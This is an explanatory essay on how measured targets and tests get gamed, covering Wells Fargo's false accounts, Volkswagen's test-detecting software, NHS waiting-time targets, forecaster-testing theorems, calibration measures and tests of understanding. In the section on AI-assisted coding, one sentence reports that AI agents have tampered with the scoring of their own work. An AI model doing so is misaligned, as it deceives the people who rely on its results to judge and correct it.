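The American bank Wells Fargo judged its branches by how many products they sold to each customer, and for years its slogan called for eight. A high number should have meant that customers liked the bank enough to bring it more business. But employees under pressure to meet sales quotas opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the practice in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015.

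Consultants then searched the bank's records for cases where an employee had moved money from a customer's existing account into a new one and soon moved it back, to make the new account seem in use. In 2016 regulators announced that about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications might have been unauthorised, and fined the bank $185 million. The bank had sacked about 5,300 employees. A wider search in 2017 raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. These figures are the same kind of estimate as Jacob and Levitt's. A customer may open an account, try it and change their mind, so some accounts with this pattern were probably genuine, and the search could also miss false accounts without it.

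Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The cars then turned their pollution controls fully on, so every laboratory measurement was accurate and the engineers didn't need to falsify any records. On the road, the cars turned the controls down.

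Researchers at West Virginia University exposed this in 2014 by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit on the road. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could do so on the road. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory results contained no spike or other irregularity, so no analysis of them could have revealed it. The researchers had to measure emissions under conditions that the software didn't detect as a test.

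### Whether the improvements were real

Bevan and Hood argue that when a service reports meeting its target, the government can't tell which of four things has happened. Everything may be fine. The service may have neglected work that nobody measures. It may have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or it may have missed the target and hidden that.

Some English hospitals have met targets in harmful ways. One met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in, which stopped the ambulances from answering other calls.

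Yet a good deal of evidence suggests that services did get faster. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic alterations of ambulance times added at most six percentage points to a service's result, while results had improved by up to 20 points since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real. The six-point estimate leaves out clocks started late and calls moved to another category, which Bevan and Hamblin find more troubling, so gaming as a whole may have added more.

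The other parts of the United Kingdom had similar targets but no star ratings, so they provide a comparison. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. LSE's *Improving public services* reports that by 2002 hospital waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales, although funding and goals were broadly similar. Scotland left many waiting patients out of its published figures, so England's lead over Scotland was probably larger than those figures show.

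English hospitals falsified some waiting lists too. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting at only three. If these organisations were typical, fraud could explain only a small part of the large difference between the countries, though nobody checked the figures systematically.

Patient surveys are a useful check on the official figures, because patients have no reason to help a hospital meet its target. In a survey for 2002–03, 69% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. In 2004–05, 77% said so, while the official figure was 96%. The 19-point gap suggests that hospitals exaggerated, although patients may also misremember how long they waited or start counting earlier. But the patients' figure rose by eight points between the surveys, which suggests that waits did get shorter.

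In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. His opponent, James Gubb, replied that they had led hospitals to ignore underlying problems that mattered to patients. Both can be right, because shorter waits are weak evidence of good treatment. Another study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care.

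Bevan and Hamblin also defend targets against the charge that they invite gaming. They argue that people are unlikely to take a measure seriously if they have no reason to game it. Wales had the same ambulance target as England, but without the public shaming. When its service kept missing 75%, the government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those as well. On this view, governments should keep pressing services to meet their targets and spend more on catching people who cheat.

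England did too little of that. Goodhart points out that officials who set a target want to report success, so they may tolerate manipulation when they notice it. The inspectors had named Wiltshire's ambulance service among the worst offenders, yet its control-room staff altered nearly 600 more category A times between April 2005 and July 2006.

Bevan and Hood recommend regular data audits, in-person visits, and some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure and when, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also measuring how often crews restart a patient's heart. The eight-minute target rested partly on Scottish research into cardiac arrests, in which only 6% of patients reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that survival would rise to between 8% and 10% if crews arrived within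 eight or five minutes. If recorded times improve but crews don't restart more hearts, the times may be wrong and should be checked.

The government later changed the target. Under the old rules, a paramedic on a motorcycle could stop the clock even if the patient needed an ambulance to get to hospital. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a new seven-minute target, which counts the time until the right vehicle arrives.

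### Twice as much code

Software companies have long struggled to measure programmers' output, and AI tools have made the usual counts easier to raise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

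The order gave developers a motive for gaming, but the result doesn't show that they did it. In the model above, Ann's score doubles from 2.5b to 5b if AI raises her ability at real work from 2 to 4.5, or if it leaves her ability unchanged and raises her ease of gaming from 0.5 to 3. The steady share of reversed changes is evidence against careless work, but not against padding, because a developer who splits one good change into two small ones doubles the count without making the code any worse.

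Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). With a 180% increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Padding could produce that gap, but so could several ordinary causes. People still have to review and test the code, and they may not have become any faster. Each release may contain more improvements than it used to. The number of downloads depends on how much new software people want, which needn't rise just because programmers can write more of it. A company can also get this result without setting any target for activity, in which case its developers have little reason to pad their counts. (Gaming doesn't need a human, either, since AI agents have tampered with the scoring of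 their own work.)

A firm could check whether its developers were padding by comparing the size of their changes before and after the order. It could also ask experienced engineers to judge how useful a sample of the changes was, without telling them which were made before the order.

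## Whether a forecasting record can expose an ignorant forecaster

Economists and statisticians have proved that, for a large class of tests, even a long record of forecasts needn't show whether the forecaster knows anything. This is true even when nobody has falsified the record. Ambulance staff and teachers could alter the records that people judged them by, but a weather forecaster usually can't, because he publishes a probability of rain every evening and everyone can see whether it rains.

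The usual set-up has a tester, Alice, and a forecaster, Bob. Alice announces a test. Bob reads it, then gives a probability of rain every day until Alice rejects him or ends the test. If Bob is a true expert, he knows the real probabilities and reports them. These needn't be close to 0 or 1, since a true expert on a fair coin would say 50% every time. Otherwise Bob is an uninformed forecaster, who knows nothing about the process that produces the rain but knows how Alice will judge his forecasts.

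Alice could catch every uninformed forecaster by rejecting everybody, so the theory also requires that a true expert nearly always pass, whatever process produces the weather.

### Matching the average

One simple test compares Bob's average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. The two end up close together for a true expert, so Alice might reject Bob if they differ by more than 0.05 after 1,000 days.

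*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that passes this test without any knowledge of the weather. Bob keeps a running total of his errors, each being the forecast minus the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day). He forecasts 0.5 on the first day. After that he forecasts 1 whenever the total is negative, because his forecasts have been too low, and 0 whenever it is positive.

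| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The total is always 0.5 or −0.5. When it is −0.5, Bob says 1, so rain leaves it unchanged and a dry day raises it to 0.5. When it is 0.5, he says 0, so a dry day leaves it unchanged and rain lowers it to −0.5. After 100 days his average error is ±0.5 ÷ 100 = ±0.005, whatever the weather did. A true expert forecasting a fair coin would typically be off by about 0.04, so Bob looks better than the expert.

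But his forecasts are terrible. He is always certain from the second day on, and in the table he is wrong on two of those four days.

### Passing a calibration test

Alice could catch this rule by looking separately at the days when Bob said 1, since it should have rained on all of them. She would then be testing calibration, which means checking that it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a true expert's forecasts eventually become calibrated, so a calibration test meets Alice's condition.

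No fixed rule can pass this test on every sequence of outcomes. If Bob computes his forecasts from past weather by a fixed rule, it could rain whenever he says less than 50% and stay dry whenever he says 50% or more. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that if Bob chooses his forecasts partly at random, in the right way, they will eventually be calibrated, with probability one, on any sequence of outcomes.

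A simple method of this kind uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a separate error total for each. If one of the totals is zero, Bob makes that forecast. Otherwise, it must have rained too often on the 0% days and too rarely on the 100% days, so there are two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, with too much rain on the lower one and too little on the higher one. Bob picks between these two at random. If it rains, the error grows if he said 40% and shrinks if he said 50%, and a dry day does the opposite. With the right odds, these changes nearly cancel on average whatever the weather does, so large errors don't build up. A finer scale brings the forecasts closer to perfect calibration.

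### A theorem about every test of this kind

An uninformed forecaster can also pass stricter calibration tests, such as those that require the averages to match on even-numbered days or on days after rain. Olszewski and Sandroni then proved a result that covers every test in which Alice uses only the forecasts Bob actually made and the outcomes that occurred. If a true expert passes such a test with a probability of at least 1 − ε whatever process generates the outcomes, an uninformed forecaster can pass it with a probability of at least 1 − ε − δ, where δ is as small as he likes. For example, if experts pass 95% of the time, Bob can pass 94.9% of the time, however much data Alice collects.

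Because Bob randomises, "pass" here means that, for every possible sequence of weather, the chance that Alice rejects him is at most ε + δ. Bob draws a complete plan for his forecasts at random before the first day. The chance comes entirely from this draw, so he doesn't need any luck with the weather.

A simple example shows how an ignorant forecaster can pass a test. Suppose the climate is either wet, with a 90% chance of rain each day, or dry, with a 10% chance, and Bob doesn't know which. He can claim that a fair coin toss at the beginning decided the climate, and make the forecasts that follow from this. Nature might work that way, in which case his forecasts would be correct, and Alice's test must pass correct forecasts at least 95% of the time. Bob's chance of passing would then be the average of his chances in the wet climate and the dry one. Since neither chance can exceed 100%,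 both must be at least 90% for the average to reach 95%. Bob therefore passes at least 90% of the time in either climate, without knowing which one he is in.

The general proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature, in which Nature chooses the weather and Bob wins if Alice doesn't reject him. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities first, Bob could announce them and win at least 1 − ε of the time, as a true expert would. By the minimax theorem, a player who can always do this well after seeing the opponent's odds also has a single random strategy that does practically as well whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, that strategy is to choose each move with equal probability. The theorem's technical conditions hold here because Alice ignores forecasts for days that haven't come.

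A proof like this shows that a winning strategy exists but not how to find it, as Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*. An uninformed forecaster could pass some tests only by doing an enormous amount of computation.

Other tests are easy to beat. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, considers one in which Bob passes if he gave the weather that occurred a higher probability than some benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin and the test lasts ten days. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and the coin gives each a probability of 1/1,024. Bob picks one at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. He beats the benchmark unless the sequence he ruled out is the one that occurs, so he passes at least 99.9% of the time. His forecast for the first day is either 49.95% or 50.05%. (Alice would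 fail a true expert on a fair coin, who only ties with the benchmark, so this test doesn't even meet her condition.)

### Forecasts for weather that never happened

Alice can get round the theorem by asking Bob for a complete theory at the start, instead of just a forecast each day. The theory must give a forecast for each day after every possible history. It would include statements such as "if it rains tomorrow, the chance of rain the day after is 80%", even if tomorrow turns out dry. In 2006 Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg used an extra assumption from set theory to show that asking for such a theory makes a non-manipulable test possible. True experts pass such a test, but no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing it. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one without the assumption.

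In a simplified version, Alice makes an endless list of weather sequences, chosen so that any opening run of days matches the start of at least one of them. For each sequence, she uses Bob's theory to find a number of days such that the weather is extremely unlikely to match the sequence for that long and later depart from it. She requires a smaller probability for each successive sequence, so that the probabilities add up to at most, say, 1 in 1,000. She rejects Bob if the weather matches any listed sequence for its chosen number of days and later departs from it.

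A true expert has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If Bob is uninformed, he can pick his theory at random from as many as he likes, but some sequences follow the list for so long before departing from it that Alice would reject nearly all of those theories. To set the waiting times, Alice has to know how likely Bob thinks various sequences are, including ones that never occur.

A complete theory for only 20 days contains 1,048,575 forecasts. A computer model can supply them, but a person who gives clients a forecast each morning can't. The guarantee is also weak, because Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that there are sequences on which Alice would catch an uninformed forecaster, not that she probably will. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove that if Bob picks any deadline in advance, he can draw a theory that will very probably survive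 until then, whatever the weather and whatever test Alice uses. Requiring a complete theory therefore doesn't solve the problem if Alice has to decide by a fixed date.

### Assuming something about the weather

Alice's condition protects true experts on every conceivable process. If she knows something about the weather, she can exclude the processes she considers impossible from the condition. Suppose she knows that the climate is either wet or dry and doesn't allow Bob to answer that a coin toss decided which. He must then name one, and he can't guarantee much more than a 50% chance of passing. With 100 clearly different climates, he couldn't guarantee much more than 1%.

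Pomatto works out when this approach succeeds. An outsider could spread her belief over the allowed processes and forecast accordingly. Alice can have a reliable test exactly when some such outsider would make forecasts very unlike those of any single allowed process. The best test compares Bob with such an outsider and passes him if he gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than she did. Her forecasts serve as a baseline because they need only the general knowledge that Alice already has.

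Alice could instead rule out processes that are too much like a fair coin, as Olszewski and Sandroni suggest. She passes Bob only if he gives the actual weather at least, for example, 20 times the probability that a fair coin would. If every day has either a 10% or a 90% chance of rain, a true expert will pass more than 99% of the time over 50 days. But if someone chose the weather by tossing a fair coin, any theory Bob announced would pass at most 5% of the time. Averaged over all possible sequences of 50 days, an uninformed Bob therefore fails at least 95% of the time. There must be at least one sequence on which he fails that often, so he can't be confident of passing. However, Alice also rejects an expert who correctly says 50% every day.

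Suppose a tester knows only that the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Sandroni and Shmaya prove that an uninformed forecaster can still pass on any finite record, but that if the record is infinite, there is a test that such a forecaster can't manipulate.

In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), Alice starts with beliefs about which processes are likely, and she updates them and makes her own forecasts as the weather comes in. Bob passes if his forecasts end up giving the observed weather a higher probability than hers do and keep differing enough from hers. Without the second requirement, he could get ahead by luck and then copy her forever. An uninformed forecaster has no chance of passing this test, according to Alice's initial beliefs. The test will fail a true expert if Alice's forecasts quickly become as good as his, but she then has little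 need for him.

### Comparing forecasters and paying them

Alice could also test several forecasters against one another. If she knows that at least one of them is a true expert, a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein will very probably pick out a true expert. Without that knowledge, comparing forecasters can fail as badly as testing one alone. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) reports a 2009 proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that two uninformed forecasters can each pass a comparative test without coordinating, even with infinite data.

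Another idea is to offer a contract that only a true expert would accept. Suppose Alice pays Bob $1,000 for his theory but fines him $10,000 if her test rejects it, and that the test rejects true experts 5% of the time. If Bob is an expert, he expects to gain $500. If he is ignorant but can pass the test anyway, he expects to gain almost as much, so he accepts too. With a non-manipulable test, there may be weather on which an ignorant Bob fails 95% of the time and loses $8,500 on average. He will refuse if he judges offers by their worst case, though Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that a less pessimistic charlatan might sign anyway.

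Barreras and Riascos propose paying each forecaster the rival's squared error minus his own, plus a small bonus. A true expert can expect at least the bonus. An uninformed forecaster who thinks the chance of rain could be 20% or 80% does best to say 50%, but he expects to lose 0.09 before the bonus if his rival knows the true chance. If he is cautious, he will refuse the contract when the bonus is below 0.09, though their formula would set it at 0.18 in this example, which is high enough for him to accept. The contract relies on each forecaster worrying that the other is an expert, so two uninformed forecasters can both collect the bonus by agreeing to give the same forecast.

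In all these models, an expert already knows the probabilities. In December 2026 Whitmeyer and Zhang, in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead defined expertise as the ability to learn them. In their example, the chance that something succeeds, such as a clinical trial, is either 75% or 25%. A specialist can run a pilot study that points to the right probability 75% of the time, but a charlatan can't.

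Suppose Alice pays Bob $45, asks him which result he thinks less likely, and fines him $100 if it happens. The pilot study costs $5. A specialist who initially thinks the two models equally likely can run the study and name the result it makes look less likely. That result has a 37.5% chance of happening, so the specialist expects to gain 45 − 37.50 − 5 = $2.50. A charlatan with the same initial opinion faces a 50% chance of the fine and expects to lose $5, so he declines. A specialist who already leans strongly towards one model can accept without doing the study.

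A confident charlatan will also accept. If he is 80% sure of one model, he thinks the less likely result has a 35% chance and expects to gain $10. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that every expert would accept can deter every charlatan, because a charlatan may hold any opinion that an expert may hold. Contracts like these deter people who know they are ignorant, but many bad forecasters don't know that they are.

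### Calibration scores that reward honesty

So far Alice has only passed or failed people, but researchers also use calibration as a score. Someone who always states the base rate can be perfectly calibrated, just as someone who never forecast a tornado would have had a higher percentage of correct forecasts than Finley. If dry and rainy days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is as well calibrated as one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%.

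The problem is worse in small samples. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that every calibration measure known at the time can reward a forecaster for hiding knowledge. The most familiar one, expected calibration error, groups together all the cases with the same forecast, finds the gap between that forecast and the frequency of the event in the group, and averages the gaps over all cases. Suppose there are 100 patients whose true risks of some disease are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A doctor who says 50% for everyone has a single group of 100, and the expected gap is only about 0.04. A doctor who states each patient's true risk gives 100 different forecasts, so each group contains one patient, who either has the disease or doesn't. The gap is then at least one third for every patient and averages about 0.48, so this doctor's score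 is about twelve times worse. Researchers often group similar forecasts together, which reduces the incentive to hide knowledge but doesn't remove it.

Hartline and colleagues propose a replacement, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It is the average, over every possible cut-off between 0 and 1, of the following calculation:

- Split the cases into those with forecasts below the cut-off and those with forecasts at or above it.
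- In each group, add up the errors (forecast minus outcome) and square the total.
- Add the two squares and divide by T², where T is the number of cases.

Familiar measures divide by the size of each group, so a forecaster can gain by putting everyone into one large group, where chance errors average out. The new measure doesn't. If the forecaster states the true probabilities p and the outcomes are independent, the expected square of a group's total is just the sum of p(1 − p) over its members. Adding the groups gives the same sum however the forecasts divide the cases, so an honest forecaster's expected score is

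Σ p(1 − p) ÷ T²

False forecasts can't reduce this, and any bias they create within a group adds to it.

Honest forecasting now gives a better expected score, but only slightly. In the example with 100 patients, the honest doctor expects a score of 0.00241 and the one who always says 50% expects 0.00250. The second doctor's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0035, so nobody could tell the two apart from one such sample. The measure no longer penalises knowledge, but it still measures only calibration. To find out which doctor knows more about individual patients, the hospital would do better to compare their squared errors over many cases.

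The proof also requires the forecaster to give all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. Daily weather forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast, which gives them more ways to manipulate the score. Qiao and Zhao (2025) report in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that under most measures, even someone certain of rain can gain by saying 50%. They also want a low error to guarantee that people who act on the forecasts won't do much worse than if they had known the base rate from the start. They prove that a measure with this guarantee can't also be truthful if it gives a low error to someone who correctly says 50% for fair coins. But if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, a measure can have the guarantee and be approximately truthful. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two standards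 of approximate truthfulness, one that limits the gain from lying to a fixed amount and one that limits it to a fixed factor.

### What this means for real forecasters

The theorems are about worst-case guarantees, and *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster passes a one-day test by giving rain a chance of at least 50% when it rains, or a lower chance when it stays dry. A true expert does worst when the real chance is 50%, and then passes half the time. An uninformed forecaster who picks a side at random also passes half the time, so by the worst-case standard the test is useless. But if the real chance is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the expert passes 75% of the time. Over 100 such days, the expert would be on the right side about 75 times and the guesser about 50 times, and the guesser would rarely match the expert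 by luck.

Stewart argues that requiring a test to pass true experts on every process is hard to justify, because the requirement makes sense only for a tester with an extreme aversion to uncertainty. Forecasting tournaments that rank people by squared error don't meet it. A true expert scores poorly on questions that are close to coin tosses, and organisers accept this because everyone answers the same questions. An uninformed forecaster can't expect to match a true expert's score when the events are predictable, so the theorem doesn't make such tournaments pointless, although forecasters can still win them by exaggerating.

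Bob also has to know the test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that he can pass even a test Alice picks at random, provided he knows the odds, but that he can't pass every such test at once. Alice can therefore make manipulation much harder by choosing the test after she has the forecasts. For example, a forecaster who has tuned his numbers to match the overall average is likely to fail if she checks calibration.

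Studies of real people provide direct evidence that testing works. *Expert Status and Performance* describes a series of workshops with scientific experts in which every group contained at least one person who was consistently more accurate than most. Qualifications, experience and the opinion of colleagues were poor guides to who these people were, and the researchers concluded that the only way to find them was to test them. Whitmeyer and Zhang also cite a study of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, in which people who revised their forecasts more often looked up more information and became more accurate over time, although their first forecasts were no better than other people's. Neither study shows how well the tests would work against someone who set out to beat them.

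A pass can still mislead people who want to use the forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni note that forecasts made to pass a test may stay far from the true probabilities forever. Perfect calibration has some value, because someone who acts on the forecasts will do at least as well as someone who knows only the base rate. But a farmer choosing whether to harvest on Tuesday or Wednesday needs to know how the days differ, and forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without showing this.

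Forecasts can be useful even when the forecaster is a fraud. The oracle of Delphi in ancient Greece, whose priests claimed to get their predictions from the gods, inspired Silva's model of a fake expert. Historians have suggested that the predictions were good because rulers and other influential people came from far away to consult the priests and brought news. In the model, the fake expert uses what earlier clients have revealed to advise later ones, and the advice can be as good as a real expert's. When it is, no record of predictions, however long, will expose the fraud. The clients may not mind, but the expert has to keep up the pretence, because without new clients there would be no more news to base the advice on.

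## What understanding adds, and which tests look for it

The priests at Delphi lacked a real expert's understanding, which would have mattered when a client asked about something no earlier visitor had brought news of. Otherwise, if their advice was as good as an expert's, their clients had little reason to care. Many philosophers who write about understanding say roughly that someone who understands a subject grasps how things in it depend on one another, and can therefore work out what would happen if one of them changed.

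### Questions about changed conditions

The philosopher James Woodward calls the questions that bring this out "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Suppose one student has memorised that a pendulum a metre long takes about two seconds to swing across and back. Another knows that the time depends on the length and on gravity:

T = 2π√(L/g)

Both answer the textbook question correctly, but only the second can say that a heavier weight would make no difference, that a four-metre pendulum would take about four seconds, and that the one-metre pendulum would take nearly five on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong.

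A student can memorise the formula for a pendulum's period too, so an examiner might ask about a pendulum in a freely falling lift. It wouldn't swing, because the weight and the lift fall together and nothing pulls the weight back towards the middle. To work this out, a student has to know what g stands for as well as where it goes in the formula.

Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, including explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion when the reasons are slightly different. Someone who accepts a correct explanation on an expert's word may know why something is so and still lack these abilities. Other philosophers, such as Stephen Grimm, think understanding is a kind of knowledge of what depends on what. An examiner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides expect a person who understands to answer what-if questions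 correctly.

### Feynman's students in Brazil

The physicist Richard Feynman taught in Rio de Janeiro in the early 1950s and described his students in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). He asked them how to tell which way a single strip of polarising film was oriented, and nobody knew. He then asked about Brewster's angle, the angle at which light reflected from a surface is completely polarised. They recited the definition at once and could say which way the light is polarised. They still couldn't answer his first question, even though sunlight was reflecting off the bay outside the window. When he told them to look at the water through the film and turn it, they were amazed.

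Another student did well in an oral exam. He said that light passing at an angle through a sheet of material comes out parallel to its original path but shifted sideways, and he calculated the shift. Afterwards Feynman asked him what would happen to the image of an object seen through a thick piece of glass if he tilted the glass. The student said the image would turn by twice the angle of the tilt, which is what a mirror does. He hadn't realised that his calculation applied to glass.

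This student had learned more than a memorised sentence, because he could do the calculation. But he couldn't connect the calculation to a piece of glass, and the exam didn't test whether he could.

Feynman wrote this decades later and liked a good story. He also says that when he told an audience in Brazil that two students in his class had done well, both stood up and said they had been educated abroad. His stories are weak evidence about a country's schools, but the two conversations show, even if they weren't typical, that a person can pass an exam on a principle without recognising an example of it.

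### A machine with a reply to everything

Answering what-if questions is still only behaviour, and perhaps something could answer them all without understanding anything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagines programmers who write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies make sense, and a machine that stores the list. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the questioner responds, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

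The machine gives a sensible reply to any question, including what-if questions. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer has already thought of every clever thing it types. He compares it to a chess player who relays moves between two grandmasters, as Derren Brown later did on television.

Alan Turing had proposed testing a machine by whether a judge could tell its typed answers from a person's, and some people concluded that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block was attacking that definition. If he is right, it also matters how a system produces its replies. In his view, Martians with brains quite different from ours could be intelligent, but a system that only looks up stored replies couldn't.

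One objection is that no such store could exist. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a single conceivable exception refutes a definition.

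He also points out that the programmers could save space by storing one reply to each thing the questioner might say, instead of every whole conversation. By his figures, this doesn't help much. Even if each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could hold one reply, the store would cover only five questions.

Some of Block's opponents would add to the definition that the system mustn't rely on a search that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. If so, a tester wouldn't in principle need to look inside.

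Block seems right about the definition, but in practice an examiner who talks freely with a candidate for an hour can be sure that the candidate isn't using a complete store of replies, because nothing could hold one. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has defended Turing's test along these lines. But the examiner can't rule out what Block calls a hybrid, which combines a modest store of replies with a bag of tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. People who weren't trying to catch it out often took it seriously.

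### Expertise as a stock of shortcuts

Human experts may be hybrids too. The psychologist Herbert Simon held that an expert's intuition is nothing more than recognition, and that chess masters play well partly because they have learned tens of thousands of patterns. On this view, expertise is just a large enough stock of reliable shortcuts, with nothing else for a test to detect.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that shortcuts can even beat fuller analysis. Someone using one of his rules, "take the best", to judge which of two cities has more people checks clues such as whether a city is the capital or has a team in the top football league. They start with the most reliable clue and stop at the first one on which the cities differ, which settles the answer. Gigerenzer, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues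 together, on 20 problems of this kind.

| | Correct on the cases used to set up the method | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |

Regression did better than the cruder method on the old cases but worse on the new ones. It had more numbers to adjust, so it fitted chance patterns in the old cases that didn't recur. We therefore can't dismiss a strategy as a trick just because it is simple or leaves things out.

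Another of Gigerenzer's examples is catching a ball. A fielder who watches a high ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant will get to the right place without calculating where the ball will land. The fielder couldn't have pointed to the spot beforehand, but doesn't need to in order to make the catch.

Unlike cheap tricks, these shortcuts rely on patterns that exist outside the test. Large cities tend to have good football teams, for example, whereas extreme answer options tend to be wrong only because of how people write exams. Gigerenzer stresses that each rule suits only some environments, and he counts choosing the right rule as part of the skill. Someone who reliably knew when each shortcut would stop working would have much of what Woodward and Hills call understanding.

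The two views differ most clearly on cases unlike anything the candidate has met. A stock of shortcuts built from experience may contain nothing that fits, as happened when opponents steered KataGo into rings it had rarely seen. Much routine expert work never includes such a case, and Gigerenzer's account may be all we need for that work. It's less reassuring when a doctor has to notice that a patient isn't a routine case.

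### When a failure comes from the test

Experts also make mistakes on things they understand. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. Most English speakers get lost when they hear "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died." With pencil and paper they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. They know the grammar they need, but their short-term memory is too limited to apply it as they listen.

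A single wrong answer can easily mislead an examiner. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidates have an ability but slip on 10% of questions, and the other 100 lack it and get 80% wrong. One question will then produce 90 wrong answers from people with the ability and only 80 from people without it. If everyone who failed gets a second question, and errors are independent, about nine people with the ability and 64 without it will fail again, so two failures are much better evidence than one that a candidate lacks the ability.

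This works only for random slips. An able candidate may fail an ambiguous question every time, just as a candidate with a reliable trick passes every time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) checked for both kinds of error in everyday reasoning. In one item, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the person has to say where Chicago is now. The researchers gave 70 people the questions and later repeated the ones each person had got wrong. People were moderately consistent, so some errors were probably slips and others reflected how they had understood the problem.

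Examiners may also be at fault. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews the evidence on marking, which is discouraging. In British clinical exams for hospital doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a study of programming assignments, 28 graders using the same marking guide showed almost no agreement with each other, and were inconsistent even when they marked the same work again.

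Comparisons between people and machines need the same care. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, used to advertise that ordinary people outperformed every AI model, but that claim is now crossed out. The human score, from nine participants, was 83.7%, and the last model below it scored 81.9%. With so few people, a 1.8-point gap couldn't have shown that the model lacked something people have.

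### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested language models for the gap that Feynman described. The models defined concepts correctly and then often failed to use them. The researchers call each such failure a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define a concept and treated this as the keystone, the question that only someone who understands the concept should get right. The models also had to produce and edit examples of the concept, and say whether a given example fitted it. Some of the material, such as entries to new poetry competitions, was too recent for the models to have seen in training. Economics doctoral students wrote examples for the game theory questions.

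| Task | Reported failure rate after a correct definition | Actual share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The models made the fewest mistakes when classifying. The first rate, which measures those mistakes, looks like the worst because the researchers doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing.

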